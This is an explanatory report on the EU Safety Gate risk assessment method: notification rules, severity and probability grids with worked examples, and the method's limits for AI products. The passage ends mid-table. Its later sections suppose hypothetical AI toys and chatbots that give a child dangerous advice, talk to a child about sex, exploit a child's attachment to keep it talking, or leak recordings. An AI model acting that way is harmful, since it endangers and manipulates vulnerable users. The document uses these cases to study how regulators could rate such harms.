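# The EU Safety Gate (RAPEX) risk assessment method and its limits for AI harms

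## What Safety Gate is and what a risk level decides

Safety Gate is the European Union's rapid alert system for dangerous non-food products. When a national authority takes a flammable costume or a toxic face cream off sale, it enters the case in the system. Authorities in the other countries then look for the same product in their own markets, and a summary appears on a public website. The 27 EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway take part. The system covers consumer goods and goods for professional use. Food, medicines and medical devices have their own alert systems, according to the European Commission's *The Safety Gate Rapid Alert System in 2024* (2025). Safety Gate was called RAPEX until the EU's 2023 product safety law renamed it.

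Safety Gate's main users are market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on the market and order corrective measures. The European Commission runs the system and checks what goes into it. Companies must report dangerous products and accidents through a connected website, and consumers can report through another.

Each alert carries a risk level of low, medium, high or serious. To set the level, an authority describes how the product could hurt someone, ranks the harm from 1 to 4, estimates how probable it is, and reads the risk level from a grid.

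### Why thirty countries need one method

An alert is of little use abroad unless the people who receive it know what the rating means, and for a long time assessors had no common method. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2018), which contains the risk assessment guidelines for consumer products (the 2019 guidelines), lists some of the older methods. One, from a 1990 report for New Zealand's consumer ministry, was a nomograph, a chart on which the assessor draws a line across several scales to read off the answer. The Belgian authorities had a matrix, and RAPEX had its own earlier method. Everyone agreed on the general principles, but the methods gave different results, which led to disputes.

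If one country rates a heater's risk leniently and its neighbour recalls the heater, consumers in the first country keep it and companies in the two countries compete on different terms. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the General Product Safety Regulation, gives these effects as the reason for a procedure to settle disputes over ratings.

The Commission responded by splitting the judgement into small steps and having the assessor write each one down, so that two assessors who disagree can at least find the step where they differ. The steps still require judgement. Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA) calls product risk assessment "a subjective process" in its guidance page *Safety Gate*, and asks for good documentation for that reason.

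### Hazard, harm, risk

A hazard is a property of a product that can cause harm. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines give the example of a ladder. Anyone who climbs a ladder can fall off, so the hazard of falling is "built into the ladder" however carefully people climb. Harm is the result of the hazard taking effect, usually an injury or an illness. For some products, it can also be damage to something else the law protects, such as the environment or property.

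The European Parliament and Council define risk as the combination of the probability of a hazard causing harm and the severity of that harm. Drain cleaner containing sodium hydroxide, for example, is a hazard because it can permanently blind a person. Gloves and goggles make injury less likely, so they lower the risk, but they do not change the hazard.

A product can also pose a risk without having any hazardous property. The guidelines' example is a reflective jacket that a driver puts on after an accident to warn oncoming traffic. If the stripes are too small for other drivers to see, the person relying on the jacket is in danger.

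The guidelines separate risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment ends once the assessor has a risk level, and risk management then covers measures such as warning labels, sales stops and recalls.

### The legal texts

The General Product Safety Directive of 2001 set up the alert system. Countries began exchanging information informally that year, and the exchange became compulsory in 2002. The Commission issued the first guidelines in April 2004. They remained in effect through 17 December 2009, according to EU Monitor's *Commission Decision of 29 April 2004*, an entry in a database of EU legislation.

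Their successor was the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 16 December 2009* (2009), usually dated 2010 after its official number, 2010/15/EU. It already set out the three-step method used today, with many of the same examples. The Commission had adapted that method from one developed for other purposes, which ranked injuries on five levels, while the guidelines use four.

Decision 2019/417 repealed the 2010 guidelines and kept their method nearly unchanged. The Commission adopted the decision in November 2018 and published it in March 2019, which is why it is dated 2018 but numbered 2019. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/975* (2023) later amended it.

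The General Product Safety Regulation replaced the 2001 Directive from 13 December 2024. It required the Commission to set criteria for rating risk in a delegated act, a binding law that the Commission makes under powers from the Parliament and the Council. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) sets out these criteria in Annex II (the 2024 criteria). They have applied since the same day, and authorities have to use them when rating a product for Safety Gate.

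The 2024 criteria have more legal force than the 2019 guidelines. The severity categories in the guidelines were "for guidance only", and an assessor could change a category if necessary and report the change. Member states must apply the categories in the 2024 criteria. They may depart from them only in exceptional cases and must justify any departure in the assessment.

The 2019 Decision may still formally be in force, because neither the three articles of the Delegated Regulation nor the General Product Safety Regulation repeals it. However, the General Product Safety Regulation does repeal the Directive on which the Decision was based, and binding criteria now serve the Decision's purpose.

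The 2019 guidelines are still worth reading. The Commission justified the new criteria by its "good experience" with those guidelines and by the need for continuity. *Recall without Product Risk*, by the law firm reuschlaw, finds that the criteria largely follow the guidelines, apart from a new list of cases in which authorities may presume a serious risk. Annex II has no worked examples, so anyone who wants to see the method applied to a hammer or a folding chair needs the 2019 guidelines.

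### One notification from start to finish

One product in the 2019 guidelines is a socket protector, a cover that keeps small children from poking metal objects into an electrical outlet. This protector's holes are so narrow that a plug's pins stick in them. A parent who pulls out the plug may pull the protector off with it without noticing, and a child may then reach the live parts. The guidelines rate the risk as serious.

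Suppose the Dutch authority orders a recall of this protector on a Monday. Under EU law, it must report the recall without delay and within four working days at the latest, so by Friday. The same duty would apply if the manufacturer had recalled the product voluntarily. A single national contact point checks the notification for completeness before sending it on.

The European Commission sets out what the notification must contain in Annex I of the Delegated Regulation. The Dutch authority must explain the defect and how it leads to the risk, state the risk level, describe the recall, and report any known accidents. It must attach the risk assessment and any test reports. It must also supply any information it has that helps identify and trace the product, such as photographs, the brand, barcode, batch number, importer and the address of the online offer. It must mark and explain any missing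 information.

The Commission then has four working days to check the notification. If it receives a complete one on Friday, it must finish by the following Thursday. If information is missing, the four days start only when that information arrives. The Commission can set a deadline for supplying it, and if the deadline passes, it decides whether to validate the notification anyway. It may also move the notification to a different category. The Commission mainly checks that the notification is complete. It does not have to repeat the risk assessment, and it accepts no liability for the accuracy of what national authorities send.

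After validation, the alert goes to the other countries, and selected information appears on the public Safety Gate Portal. If the Spanish authority then finds the protector in a shop and withdraws it, it has four working days to send a follow-up notification. It should also report if it searched specifically for the protector and found nothing. If it finds the protector and leaves it on sale, it has to explain why. If it reaches a different risk level, it has to send its own detailed assessment.

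In that dispute, Spain starts from a presumption that the product is dangerous, because a finding of danger by one country's authority creates that presumption in all the others. Any member state can ask the Commission for an opinion on the risk level. The other member states must take the opinion "into due account", but it does not bind them.

These deadlines are more uniform than the old ones. Under the European Commission's 2010 guidelines, an authority had ten days to submit an ordinary notification and three days to submit an emergency one, and other countries had up to 45 days to follow up.

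### What turns on the rating

Suppose the Dutch authority had recalled a hammer whose head is too weak, another example from the 2019 guidelines. The head can shatter on a nail and send a fragment into the user's eye. The method rates this risk as high, one level below serious. As BAuA points out, this hammer would not require a notification. It is still a dangerous product, and the authority has to deal with it.

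Notification through Safety Gate is compulsory for a serious risk and optional for a lower one. Even when the risk is lower, member states must inform the Commission of corrective measures they take under the General Product Safety Regulation, and the Commission forwards the information. Member states may use Safety Gate for this, and the European Parliament and Council encourage them to. Other countries have to report what they did about the same product only if the risk is serious. The Commission's power to impose measures across the Union, including a ban, is also limited to serious risks.

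The Regulation defines a serious risk as one that, on the basis of a risk assessment, is "considered to require rapid intervention by the market surveillance authorities", even where its effects are not immediate. On its own, this definition is nearly circular, because an authority uses the rating to decide how fast to intervene. It also gives little indication of how severe or probable the harm must be, so its content comes from the grid in the 2024 criteria.

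The European Commission's 2019 guidelines state that there is "no automatic link from risk to action", so the risk level alone does not determine the remedy. A serious risk may lead to a withdrawal, which stops goods in the supply chain, or to a recall, which brings them back from consumers. For a lower risk, a better label may be enough. But a less-than-serious risk can call for quick action when very many people own the product, or when an accident would be fatal, even if it is unlikely. The guidelines mention a fastening on a drinks container that could come loose and choke a child, a problem that a small change to the lid might remove. Authorities may also consider public perception and media coverage. They may have to act even where there is no risk, for instance when legally required markings are incomplete.

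### A method for authorities

The method is for officials assessing a finished product. Usually nobody has had an accident with the product yet, so officials have to use tests, complaints and experience with similar goods to anticipate what might happen. The Commission offers a software tool for these assessments, called SAGA (Safety Gate Assessment).

The law holds manufacturers to a stricter test. They may sell only safe products, meaning products that pose no risk or only the minimum risks compatible with their use, and they must analyse the risks themselves before sale. The 2019 guidelines therefore tell them not to use the method "just to avoid serious risks" when designing products. If a company improved its hammer only enough to lower the risk from serious to high, notification would no longer be compulsory, but the hammer would still be dangerous.

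### What the alerts are about

Authorities sent 4,671 alerts in 2025, according to *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (European Commission, 2026). That is the highest number on record, 13% more than in 2024 and more than double the 2022 figure. In 2003 there were 139. Follow-up actions rose by 35% to 5,794. The most common risks were chemicals (53% of alerts), injuries (14%) and choking (9%). Cosmetics made up 36% of the products, toys 16% and electrical appliances 11%.

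Much of this comes from BMHCA, a banned synthetic fragrance that can harm the reproductive system. It was the subject of almost eight in ten cosmetics alerts and more than a quarter of all alerts. A banned chemical is one of the cases in which an authority may presume a serious risk and skip the individual assessment. The record total is therefore weak evidence of how often anyone estimates a probability and consults the grid. It also doesn't measure how many dangerous products there are. Euronews (2026) quoted the consumer group BEUC calling the notifications the tip of the iceberg.

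Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), apps and chatbots are products, and a safe product must not create risks of depression, anxiety or poor sleep. The risk assessment method was developed around products such as hammers, ladders and drain cleaners, and it is not clear that an assessor can rank the harm a chatbot does, or express its probability as a fraction, in the same way.

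## How a harm scenario becomes a risk level

To rate the hammer with the weak head, an assessor has to turn the scenario "the head might shatter" into one of four risk levels. The European Commission's 2024 criteria set out the steps, and the worked examples come from its 2019 guidelines.

### Product, user and scenario

The assessor first identifies the product, including its packaging, warning labels and instructions, and names the hazard. If only a separable part is dangerous, such as a laptop battery that overheats, the assessor can assess that part alone. The 2019 guidelines contain a table of typical hazards, each with a typical accident and injury. For example, a sharp edge cuts someone, or a machine restarts by itself after a power cut. The assessor must also consider the product's whole life. The thin cords in an electric blanket become fragile after ten years, even if nobody has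 used it, and can then set the bedclothes on fire.

The assessor next considers who is using the product, starting with the intended user, who handles it in the expected way. If that scenario already gives a serious risk, the assessor normally doesn't need to go further. Otherwise the assessor tries scenarios involving children, older people, foreseeable misuse and bystanders, such as someone standing near a chain saw when splinters fly. Small children matter especially because they cannot read warnings and, according to the Commission, take about eight seconds to notice a hot surface. But the most vulnerable user does not always produce the highest risk. A shattering hammer could hurt a toddler badly, but this is unlikely because toddlers seldom use hammers.

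The harm scenario connects the hazard to the harm. It has at least three steps: the product has a defect or creates a dangerous situation, this leads to an accident, and the accident causes harm. The 2024 criteria allow the assessor to divide these into as many as five steps. The Commission wants the shortest path to harm because each step may lower the probability considerably, so an assessor who adds enough detail can make almost any accident look unlikely.

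### Severity

The assessor ranks the harm by how much medical treatment it needs and how far it affects the person's later life. The European Commission defines four levels of harm to health and safety:

| Level | Harm to health or safety |
|---|---|
| 4, life-threatening | The harm is or could be fatal, including brain death; or it affects reproduction or offspring; or it involves a severe loss of limbs or function, with more than about 10% disability. |
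| 3, severe | The harm normally requires a hospital stay. It affects functioning for over six months or causes a permanent loss of function. |
| 2, moderate | The person may need to visit a hospital but generally does not have to stay. Functioning may suffer for up to six months, and recovery is more or less complete. |
| 1, minor | After basic treatment, normally first aid without a doctor, the harm does not substantially hamper functioning or cause excessive pain. It is usually completely reversible. |

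A second column in the same table ranks harms to other interests, such as property or the environment, in more abstract terms.

The 2019 guidelines assign severity levels to particular injuries. A broken finger is level 2, a severed finger level 3 and a broken neck level 4. Cancer is level 4, although it may appear only years after exposure. When one accident causes several injuries, as when a motorcycle's brakes fail, the assessor ranks them together. The hammer fragment blinds the user in one eye, which is level 3, while blindness in both eyes would be level 4.

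### Probability

The probability of harm is the chance that the whole scenario happens during one product's foreseeable lifetime. The number of products sold does not affect this probability.

Few people could say offhand how likely a hammer is to blind its owner. The European Commission calls an estimate made in a single step a "guesstimate". The assessor therefore estimates each step separately and multiplies the results. For the hammer, the steps are:

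- The head breaks at some point in the hammer's life: 1/10, judging by a test of its strength.
- A piece hits the user: 1/10, because the upper body fills about a tenth of the half-sphere in front of the wall.
- The piece hits the head: 1/3, the head's share of the upper body.
- The piece hits an eye: 1/20, the eyes' share of the head.

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/20 = 1/6,000

Only the first figure is based on a test. The others are geometric calculations that assume fragments are equally likely to fly in any direction. They also depend on where the user stands, because someone close to the wall presents a larger target.

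The multiplication is valid only if each factor is conditional on the steps before it, meaning that it is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened:

P(harm) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

Neither the guidelines nor the 2024 criteria state this rule, but the hammer figures are consistent with it. The 1/20 is the chance that a piece hits an eye given that it has hit the head. If the assessor had instead used the eyes' share of the whole upper body, which is 1/60, the factor of 1/3 would be counted twice. The overall probability would then be 1/18,000, which would lower the hammer's rating from high to medium.

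### Reading the grid

The assessor now finds the row for the probability and the column for the severity. This is the full grid in the European Commission's 2024 criteria:

| Probability over the product's lifetime | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% (very frequent) | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1/10 (frequent) | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
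| Over 1/100 (common) | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1/1,000 (occasional) | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1/10,000 (unlikely) | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| Over 1/100,000 (unusual) | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Over 1/1,000,000 (rare) | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Under 1/1,000,000 (extremely rare) | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The hammer's 1/6,000 is more than 1/10,000 and less than 1/1,000. At severity 3, that makes it a high risk.

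A level 4 harm is a serious risk if its probability is above 1/10,000. For level 3 the threshold is 1/1,000, and for level 2 it is 1/100. Each step up in severity therefore counts for as much as a tenfold rise in probability. A level 1 harm is never a serious risk, even if it is almost certain. Between severity 1 and severity 2, the risk rating sometimes jumps two levels. The 2019 guidelines attribute this to the reduction from five severity levels to four.

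The socket protector has almost the same probability of harm as the hammer. In the worst scenario, a plug pulls the protector off (9/10), nobody notices (1/10), a child is playing with a thin metal object (1/10) and is unattended (1/2), the child pushes the object into the outlet (3/10), the object reaches the live part (1/2), and the shock kills the child (1/4).

9/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/2 × 3/10 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 27/160,000

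The overall probability of the scenario is about 1 in 5,900. The harm is death, which has severity level 4, so the risk is serious at this probability. The scenario has seven steps, two more than the 2024 criteria allow. An assessor can reduce these to five without changing the overall probability by combining "the protector comes off" and "nobody notices" into one step with a probability of 9/100, and the last two steps into one with a probability of 1/8.

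The European Commission also calculates the risk for an unprotected outlet and gets 3/80,000, a high risk. The defective protector is thus 4.5 times as dangerous as a bare outlet, because the chance that the child is unattended is 1/2 with the defective protector and 1/100 with the bare outlet. Presumably parents watch a child more closely when they know that an outlet is exposed. The factors therefore have to be conditional. If the calculation for the defective protector used 1/100, the result would be about 1 in 296,000, only a medium risk.

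It is also easy to use the wrong unit of time. In the guidelines' folding chair example, a person can pinch a finger while unfolding the chair. The probability is 1/50 for gripping the seat in the wrong place times 1/10 for getting caught, or 1/500, which is a low risk at severity 1. But the 1/50 appears to be the chance for a single unfolding, while the grid uses the probability over the chair's lifetime. If so, and if each unfolding carries the same risk, a person who unfolds the chair 500 times has a 63% chance of at least one pinch, which the grid rates as a high risk.

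### Checking how firm the rating is

Since the inputs are estimates, the 2019 guidelines recommend a sensitivity analysis, in which the assessor changes an input to see whether the rating changes. The European Commission's example is a candle with seeds in it. The seeds flare up (0.9) while nobody is in the room (0.3), furniture or curtains catch fire (0.5), and people elsewhere in the home inhale the toxic fumes (0.05) and die.

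0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.00675

At severity 4, this is a serious risk. Suppose the assessor doubts the last figure and lowers it from 0.05 to 0.001. The result falls to 0.000135, which is still above 1/10,000, so the risk is still serious. If the probability were another ten times lower, the risk would be high. The Commission concludes that the assessor can confidently call the candle a serious risk.

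That overstates how secure the rating is a little, because 0.000135 is only just above the threshold. If the assessor also lowered the chance that the seeds flare up from 0.9 to 0.6, the result would be 0.00009 and the rating would drop to high. Changing one factor at a time understates the uncertainty when several are doubtful. Still, the candle's rating is fairly secure, because changing it takes a fiftyfold cut in one estimate plus a cut in another.

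The hammer's high risk rating changes easily. Raising the probability by one band or the severity by one level would make it a serious risk, and lowering either would make it a medium one. In such cases, the Commission suggests that the assessor may want to take the higher level to be safe. An authority that followed this advice could report the hammer as a serious risk. However, the Commission also warns against making pessimistic assumptions at every step, and recommends "reasonable worst cases".

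### Why the highest scenario decides

Most products can hurt people in more than one way, so the assessor rates each scenario separately and gives the product the highest rating. The socket protector can also give a child a small second-degree burn. The probability of this burn is 81/160,000, three times that of death, but its severity is 1, so the risk is low. The protector is still rated a serious risk because of the electrocution scenario.

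The European Commission argues that acting on the highest risk is normally the most effective way to protect people. Choosing a scenario only for its severity or only for its likelihood would ignore the other factor. These are good reasons to compare scenarios by risk level, but they don't settle whether to add the risks together. For example, if an angle grinder has exposed wires and also tends to overheat, and each problem is a high risk, they leave open whether the grinder is a serious risk.

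The Commission says the chances of separate accidents should not be added together, for four reasons. One is that the chance of at least one accident is lower than the sum of the separate chances. This is true when both accidents can happen together, but the difference is negligible when the probabilities are small. For two independent risks of 1/6,000 each, the sum overstates the true figure by about 1 in 36 million.

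The Commission also says it would take many scenarios to reach the next probability band, because the bands differ by a factor of ten, but two are enough near the edge of a band. The claim holds for the folding chair, which can sever a finger in two ways, each with a probability of 1/6,000, because the combined probability of 1/3,000 is in the same band. But two level 3 harms at 1/1,500 each are high risks when assessed separately, and their combined probability of about 1/750 would make the risk serious.

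A more practical argument is that the estimates are rough and often cautious, so adding them up would also add up their errors. The assessor's time is therefore better spent on the scenario that matters most. This seems right when one scenario is clearly much riskier than the others.

Finally, the Commission argues that an assessor could invent hundreds of scenarios and make the total grow endlessly. This would happen only if the scenarios overlapped, so that the assessor counted the same accident repeatedly. Dividing an accident into smaller, non-overlapping cases leaves the total unchanged.

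The highest-risk rule depends on how finely the assessor divides harms into scenarios. If the assessor treats injuries to the left eye and the right eye as separate scenarios, each has a probability of 1/12,000, and the hammer's risk level drops from high to medium although the hammer hasn't changed. No sensible assessor would do this with eyes, and the instruction to take the shortest path to harm discourages it. But it would be less obvious how to separate the scenarios for a product that can cause many similar harms.

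The Commission partly makes up for this in remedies. Two risks together may justify an immediate recall where one alone would justify only a halt to sales. But the duty to notify other countries depends on the rating, and the 2024 criteria keep the highest-risk rule for that purpose.

### When authorities can skip the calculation

Under the European Commission's 2024 criteria, authorities can presume a serious risk and notify a product without an individual assessment in these cases:

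- The product is linked to "probable harm levels" of 3 or 4, and users cannot reasonably be expected to protect themselves or the company has not told them how. The risk must be inherently linked to the product's hazard.
- The company that sells the product, or the online marketplace that lists it, has itself indicated that the risk is serious.
- A company or marketplace has voluntarily recalled the product, withdrawn it or removed it from a website.
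- The product contains a chemical that EU harmonisation legislation bans, or more of it than the legislation allows.
- Well-documented evidence shows that a feature consistently leads to a serious risk. The listed examples are small parts in toys and childcare products for children under three, highly flammable children's costumes and nightwear, childcare articles that pose a drowning risk, drawstrings around the head, neck or upper chest in young children's clothes, and electrical products with defective components that can cause shocks or fires.

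If the hammer's manufacturer recalls it voluntarily, authorities can presume a serious risk, even though the risk calculated from the grid is high, which is one level lower.

reuschlaw argues that the Commission exceeded its powers here. The legal definition of risk includes probability, and a serious risk has to rest on a risk assessment. The law firm's main example is the first case on the list, where it finds the probability irrelevant. The word "probable" leaves an authority some room to consider how likely the harm is, but there is no threshold. The objection is weaker for the last case, where the Commission relies on accumulated evidence about particular defects. A lawsuit filed in March 2025 asks the EU courts to annul the whole section on presumptions, and reuschlaw gives it a good chance if it is admissible.

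The German retail federation made more practical complaints in a letter, HDE's *Delegierte Verordnung (EU) 2024/3173 vom 27. August 2024* (2025). It said that a banned chemical may be in an internal part that users never touch, and that shops remove products from websites all the time because of poor sales, a bad fit or a trademark dispute. It wanted the Commission to delete the rule on chemicals and the reference to websites. The 2019 guidelines had been closer to the federation's view on chemicals, since they stated that exceeding a limit did not automatically mean a serious risk and called for an assessment.

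Part of the German dispute came from the translation. In the original German text, these products "count as" a serious risk, which suggests that nobody can prove otherwise. The Commission corrected 15 language versions in December 2025. The German correction, in the Council of the European Union's *Berichtigung der Delegierten Verordnung (EU) 2024/3173 der Kommission* (2025), changes this to a presumption. reuschlaw had already concluded from the English and French versions that an authority could rebut the presumption with an individual assessment. An authority that chooses to do this assessment could therefore avoid classifying the chemical in the internal part as a serious risk.

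Many national delegations opposed the Delegated Regulation as a whole before it took effect, according to the Council of the European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 27.8.2024* (2024), and some complained that the Commission had not consulted them properly. The opponents did not reach the qualified majority needed to object.

### What changed between 2019 and 2024

Apart from the presumptions, these are the main differences:

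| | 2019 guidelines | 2024 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Central term | Injury | Harm |
| Severity table | Injuries and illnesses | Harms to health and safety, plus a column for other harms |
| Legal force | Guidance | Binding |
| Steps in a scenario | No fixed maximum | At most five |
| Sensitivity analysis | Recommended, with an example | Not mentioned |
| Typical hazards and injuries | Long tables | No tables |

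"Harm" is broader than "injury" and fits the new column, since damage to property or the environment is not an injury. The missing tables make the assessor's job harder. The 2019 guidelines classed a broken wrist as level 2 and a broken ankle as level 3, while the 2024 criteria leave national authorities to set their own objective criteria for applying the four definitions. An assessor can still consult the old table or run a sensitivity analysis, but the binding text does not require either.

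## Which AI harms the severity scale can rank

An authority can use the severity scale for harm from an AI system only if the system counts as a product and the scale covers that kind of harm. A robot lawnmower that cuts off someone's finger meets both conditions, but a chatbot that deepens a teenager's depression might fail either one.

### Robots, toys and chatbots as products

The General Product Safety Regulation defines a product as "any item" that is meant for consumers or likely to reach them, whether or not they pay for it. A household robot and a talking teddy bear are clearly items. Separate EU laws on machinery and toys also apply to them. The general safety requirement then covers only the risks that those laws leave out, but Safety Gate covers both kinds of risk.

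It is less clear whether chatbots count as products. The definition does not mention software, and the Regulation excludes services. A chatbot that runs on a company's servers and answers through a website looks a lot like a service. But the definition includes items that a company supplies as part of a service. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat apps and chatbots as products, but the EU courts ultimately decide how to interpret the Regulation.

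The Regulation also has rules that suit products whose behaviour changes. Where the nature of the product requires it, an assessor must consider its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". The assessor must also consider separate items that determine how the product works, such as a language model that sends a teddy bear its lines over the internet. A company other than the manufacturer takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it changes if the original risk assessment did not foresee the change and the change creates a new hazard or raises the risk. A supplier that replaced the bear's language model with a more dangerous one could therefore take on these duties.

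The Regulation's preamble quotes the World Health Organization's definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, and states that safety assessments should cover the risk that connected products pose to mental health, especially children's. A preamble creates no duties, but courts use it to interpret the articles, so it would be difficult to argue that depression falls outside "health".

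### What the AI Act adds

The EU's general law on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU's market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, applies to AI systems, and its term "product" includes every AI system within the scope of the AI Act, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 74*. A chatbot covered by the Act is therefore a product for market surveillance, even if a court decides that it is not an "item".

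The AI Act also borrows the term "product presenting a risk" from the 2019 law. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines this as a product that could harm health, safety, consumers, the environment or other public interests more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 79* applies this definition to AI systems that present risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

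An authority with sufficient reason to suspect such a risk must check whether the system complies with the AI Act. If it does not, the authority gives the company at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company fails to act, the authority restricts or bans the system and notifies the Commission and the other member states. This procedure does not require a severity level or a risk level from the grid. The corrective order depends on a breach of the Act, and therefore on which duties already apply.

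The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the AI Act's obligations. The law firm COBALT points out that the transparency duties kept their original date. The procedure for risky systems also kept its date, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* gives as August 2026.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
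| The original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| The Article 79 procedure for systems presenting a risk | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

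The National Law Review lists toys among the regulated products in the last row, but a talking bear's language model may never count as high-risk. AI in a toy can qualify as high-risk by being a safety component. The Digital Omnibus narrows that term to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the bear's model is there to entertain. The Digital Omnibus also moved machinery, including robots, to a list of products whose AI is mostly not directly subject to the AI Act. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

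A chatbot that harms its users' mental health may present a risk without breaching any AI Act duty that already applies. General product safety law is supposed to fill such gaps. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 166*, AI systems related to products must be safe even if they are not high-risk, and the General Product Safety Regulation should help ensure this.

The AI Act also changes who handles the case. If the same company built both a chatbot and the model behind it, the Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, generally supervises the chatbot. A toymaker that buys access to someone else's model stays under national supervision. For toys, existing product procedures can replace Article 79 if they give equivalent protection, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 74.4*.

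### Physical injury

The scale ranks an injury by its consequences, not its cause. A severed finger is level 3 whether a folding chair or a robot running a learning algorithm severed it. A robot that learns may be harder to predict, but that affects the probability of an injury rather than its severity.

The severity scale can also rank physical injuries that result from what an AI product says. For example, an AI teddy bear might tell a five-year-old where the family keeps the matches, and the child might light one and get burned. The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Product Safety Risk Assessment Methodology (PRISM)* (2024), which replaced the EU method in Great Britain, has nearly the same four levels and gives figures for burns. Second-degree burns over 6–15% of the body are level 2, 16–35% is level 3, and more than 35% is level 4. An assessor can use these figures whether or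 not the bear told the child where to find the matches.

PRISM's list of common hazards includes sharp edges, live wires, small parts and toxic chemicals, but not harmful speech. The longer tables in the 2019 guidelines do not include it either. This gap does not prevent the method from being used, because the European Commission's 2024 criteria identify a hazard by the adverse effect that a product can have on its users, which is broad enough to include bad advice.

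### Failed protection

Some AI products can do harm by failing to protect someone, like the reflective jacket whose stripes are too small. For instance, a camera sold to warn parents when a child falls into the pool might miss the fall. The severity is again easy to rank, because drowning is level 4.

The difficulty is where to start the scenario. PRISM describes two options for protective products. Absolute risk includes the chance that the emergency happens, while relative risk is assessed from the point where it has already happened. Suppose that over the camera's lifetime there is a 1/2,000 chance that a child falls in while nobody is watching, that the camera misses one fall in ten, and that half of the missed falls are fatal.

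Absolute risk: 1/2,000 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/40,000

Relative risk: 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/20

The EU grid rates the first result as a high risk and the second as a serious risk. PRISM keeps the absolute risk as the product's rating and allows assessors to report the relative risk beside it, because the public has little tolerance for protective products that fail. The 2024 criteria have no rule for choosing between the two.

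This category probably does not cover chatbots in general. People in a crisis may turn to a companion app, and the app may fail to detect that they are suicidal. But a company that sold the app as entertainment did not promise protection as the jacket's maker did. The General Product Safety Regulation requires assessors to consider "reasonable consumer expectations concerning safety", so one could still argue that the app is failed protection. It is simpler to assess what the chatbot said and what harm followed.

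### Psychological harm

The two criteria for ranking health harms, medical treatment and lasting loss of function, apply to mental as well as physical harms. A week of nightmares after a toy frightens a child would be level 1. Panic attacks that lead to one hospital visit and stop within a few months would be level 2. A psychosis that needs a long hospital stay and keeps someone from working for a year would be at least level 3, and suicide is level 4.

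The 2019 tables contain no psychiatric illness, so an assessor has to work out the severity levels alone. The definitions also fit some common illnesses badly. For example, a depression that lasts eight months and that a therapist treats without a hospital stay is too long for level 2, which ends at six months, but level 3 is for harm that normally requires hospitalisation. If the probability is 1/500, the risk is high at level 2 and serious at level 3, so the duty to notify other countries depends on which level the assessor chooses. If the depression left the person with more than about 10% disability, it could be level 4.

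National authorities could solve this by adding psychiatric examples to the objective criteria that the European Commission requires them to set. But unless they coordinated, two countries could choose different examples and rate the same chatbot differently, which the common method was meant to prevent.

PRISM's definition of severity includes psychological harm, but assessors normally leave it out of the harm scenarios. They discuss it afterwards in a separate step called risk evaluation, where the authority decides whether the public would tolerate the risk. PRISM's annex on the subject gives examples such as the trauma of an injury, of escaping from a burning house, or of watching a child choke, each of which follows a physical accident.

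A chatbot can cause psychological harm without a physical accident. A British assessor who follows PRISM's normal practice would then have no scenario to rate and would record the harm only as a comment at the evaluation stage. The authority could still act on that comment. The assessor could also make an exception, because PRISM says only that this is "normally" the practice. Under the EU criteria, a psychological scenario can produce a serious rating by itself, because the criteria cover harm to health without limiting it to physical harm. The EU method is better suited to chatbots in this respect, although PRISM has a page of guidance on psychological harm and the 2024 EU criteria have none.

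### A teddy bear that says the wrong things

Suppose the same teddy bear also talks to the five-year-old about sex. Most parents would want it taken off the market immediately. But the scale ranks effects on the child's health, and the most likely visible effect of one such conversation is confusion or brief distress. That is level 1 at most, and level 1 harms never count as a serious risk in the grid. The assessor would need evidence that such talk causes lasting harm to justify a higher level.

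Suppose the bear also pleads with the child not to leave whenever playtime ends. Any harm would build up over months, perhaps as anxiety or trouble making friends, and an assessor would have to decide which of these is the harm before ranking its severity.

An authority can also treat the bear as dangerous and order a recall at any risk level. The General Product Safety Regulation does not allow it to do so merely because a rival sells a bear with better filters. The authority may also be able to presume a serious risk, either because the toymaker has voluntarily removed the bear from its website or because level 3 or 4 harm is probable and most five-year-olds cannot protect themselves.

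The AI Act might also help. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) explains that one of the bans in force covers AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a person or group and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A toy bear that uses a small child's attachment to keep the child talking could fall under this ban, but someone would still have to show that the harm is significant.

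### Privacy, discrimination and other rights

If the toy bear sends recordings of the child to strangers, the main harm is to privacy, which can't be measured by how much medical treatment the child needs. The second column of the severity table in the European Commission's 2024 criteria ranks such harms by size and by how easily they can be reversed. The AI examples here are hypothetical.

| Level | Other harm | Possible AI example |
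|---|---|---|
| 4 | Large negative effect, irreversible in several aspects | Fake nude images of a person spread online |
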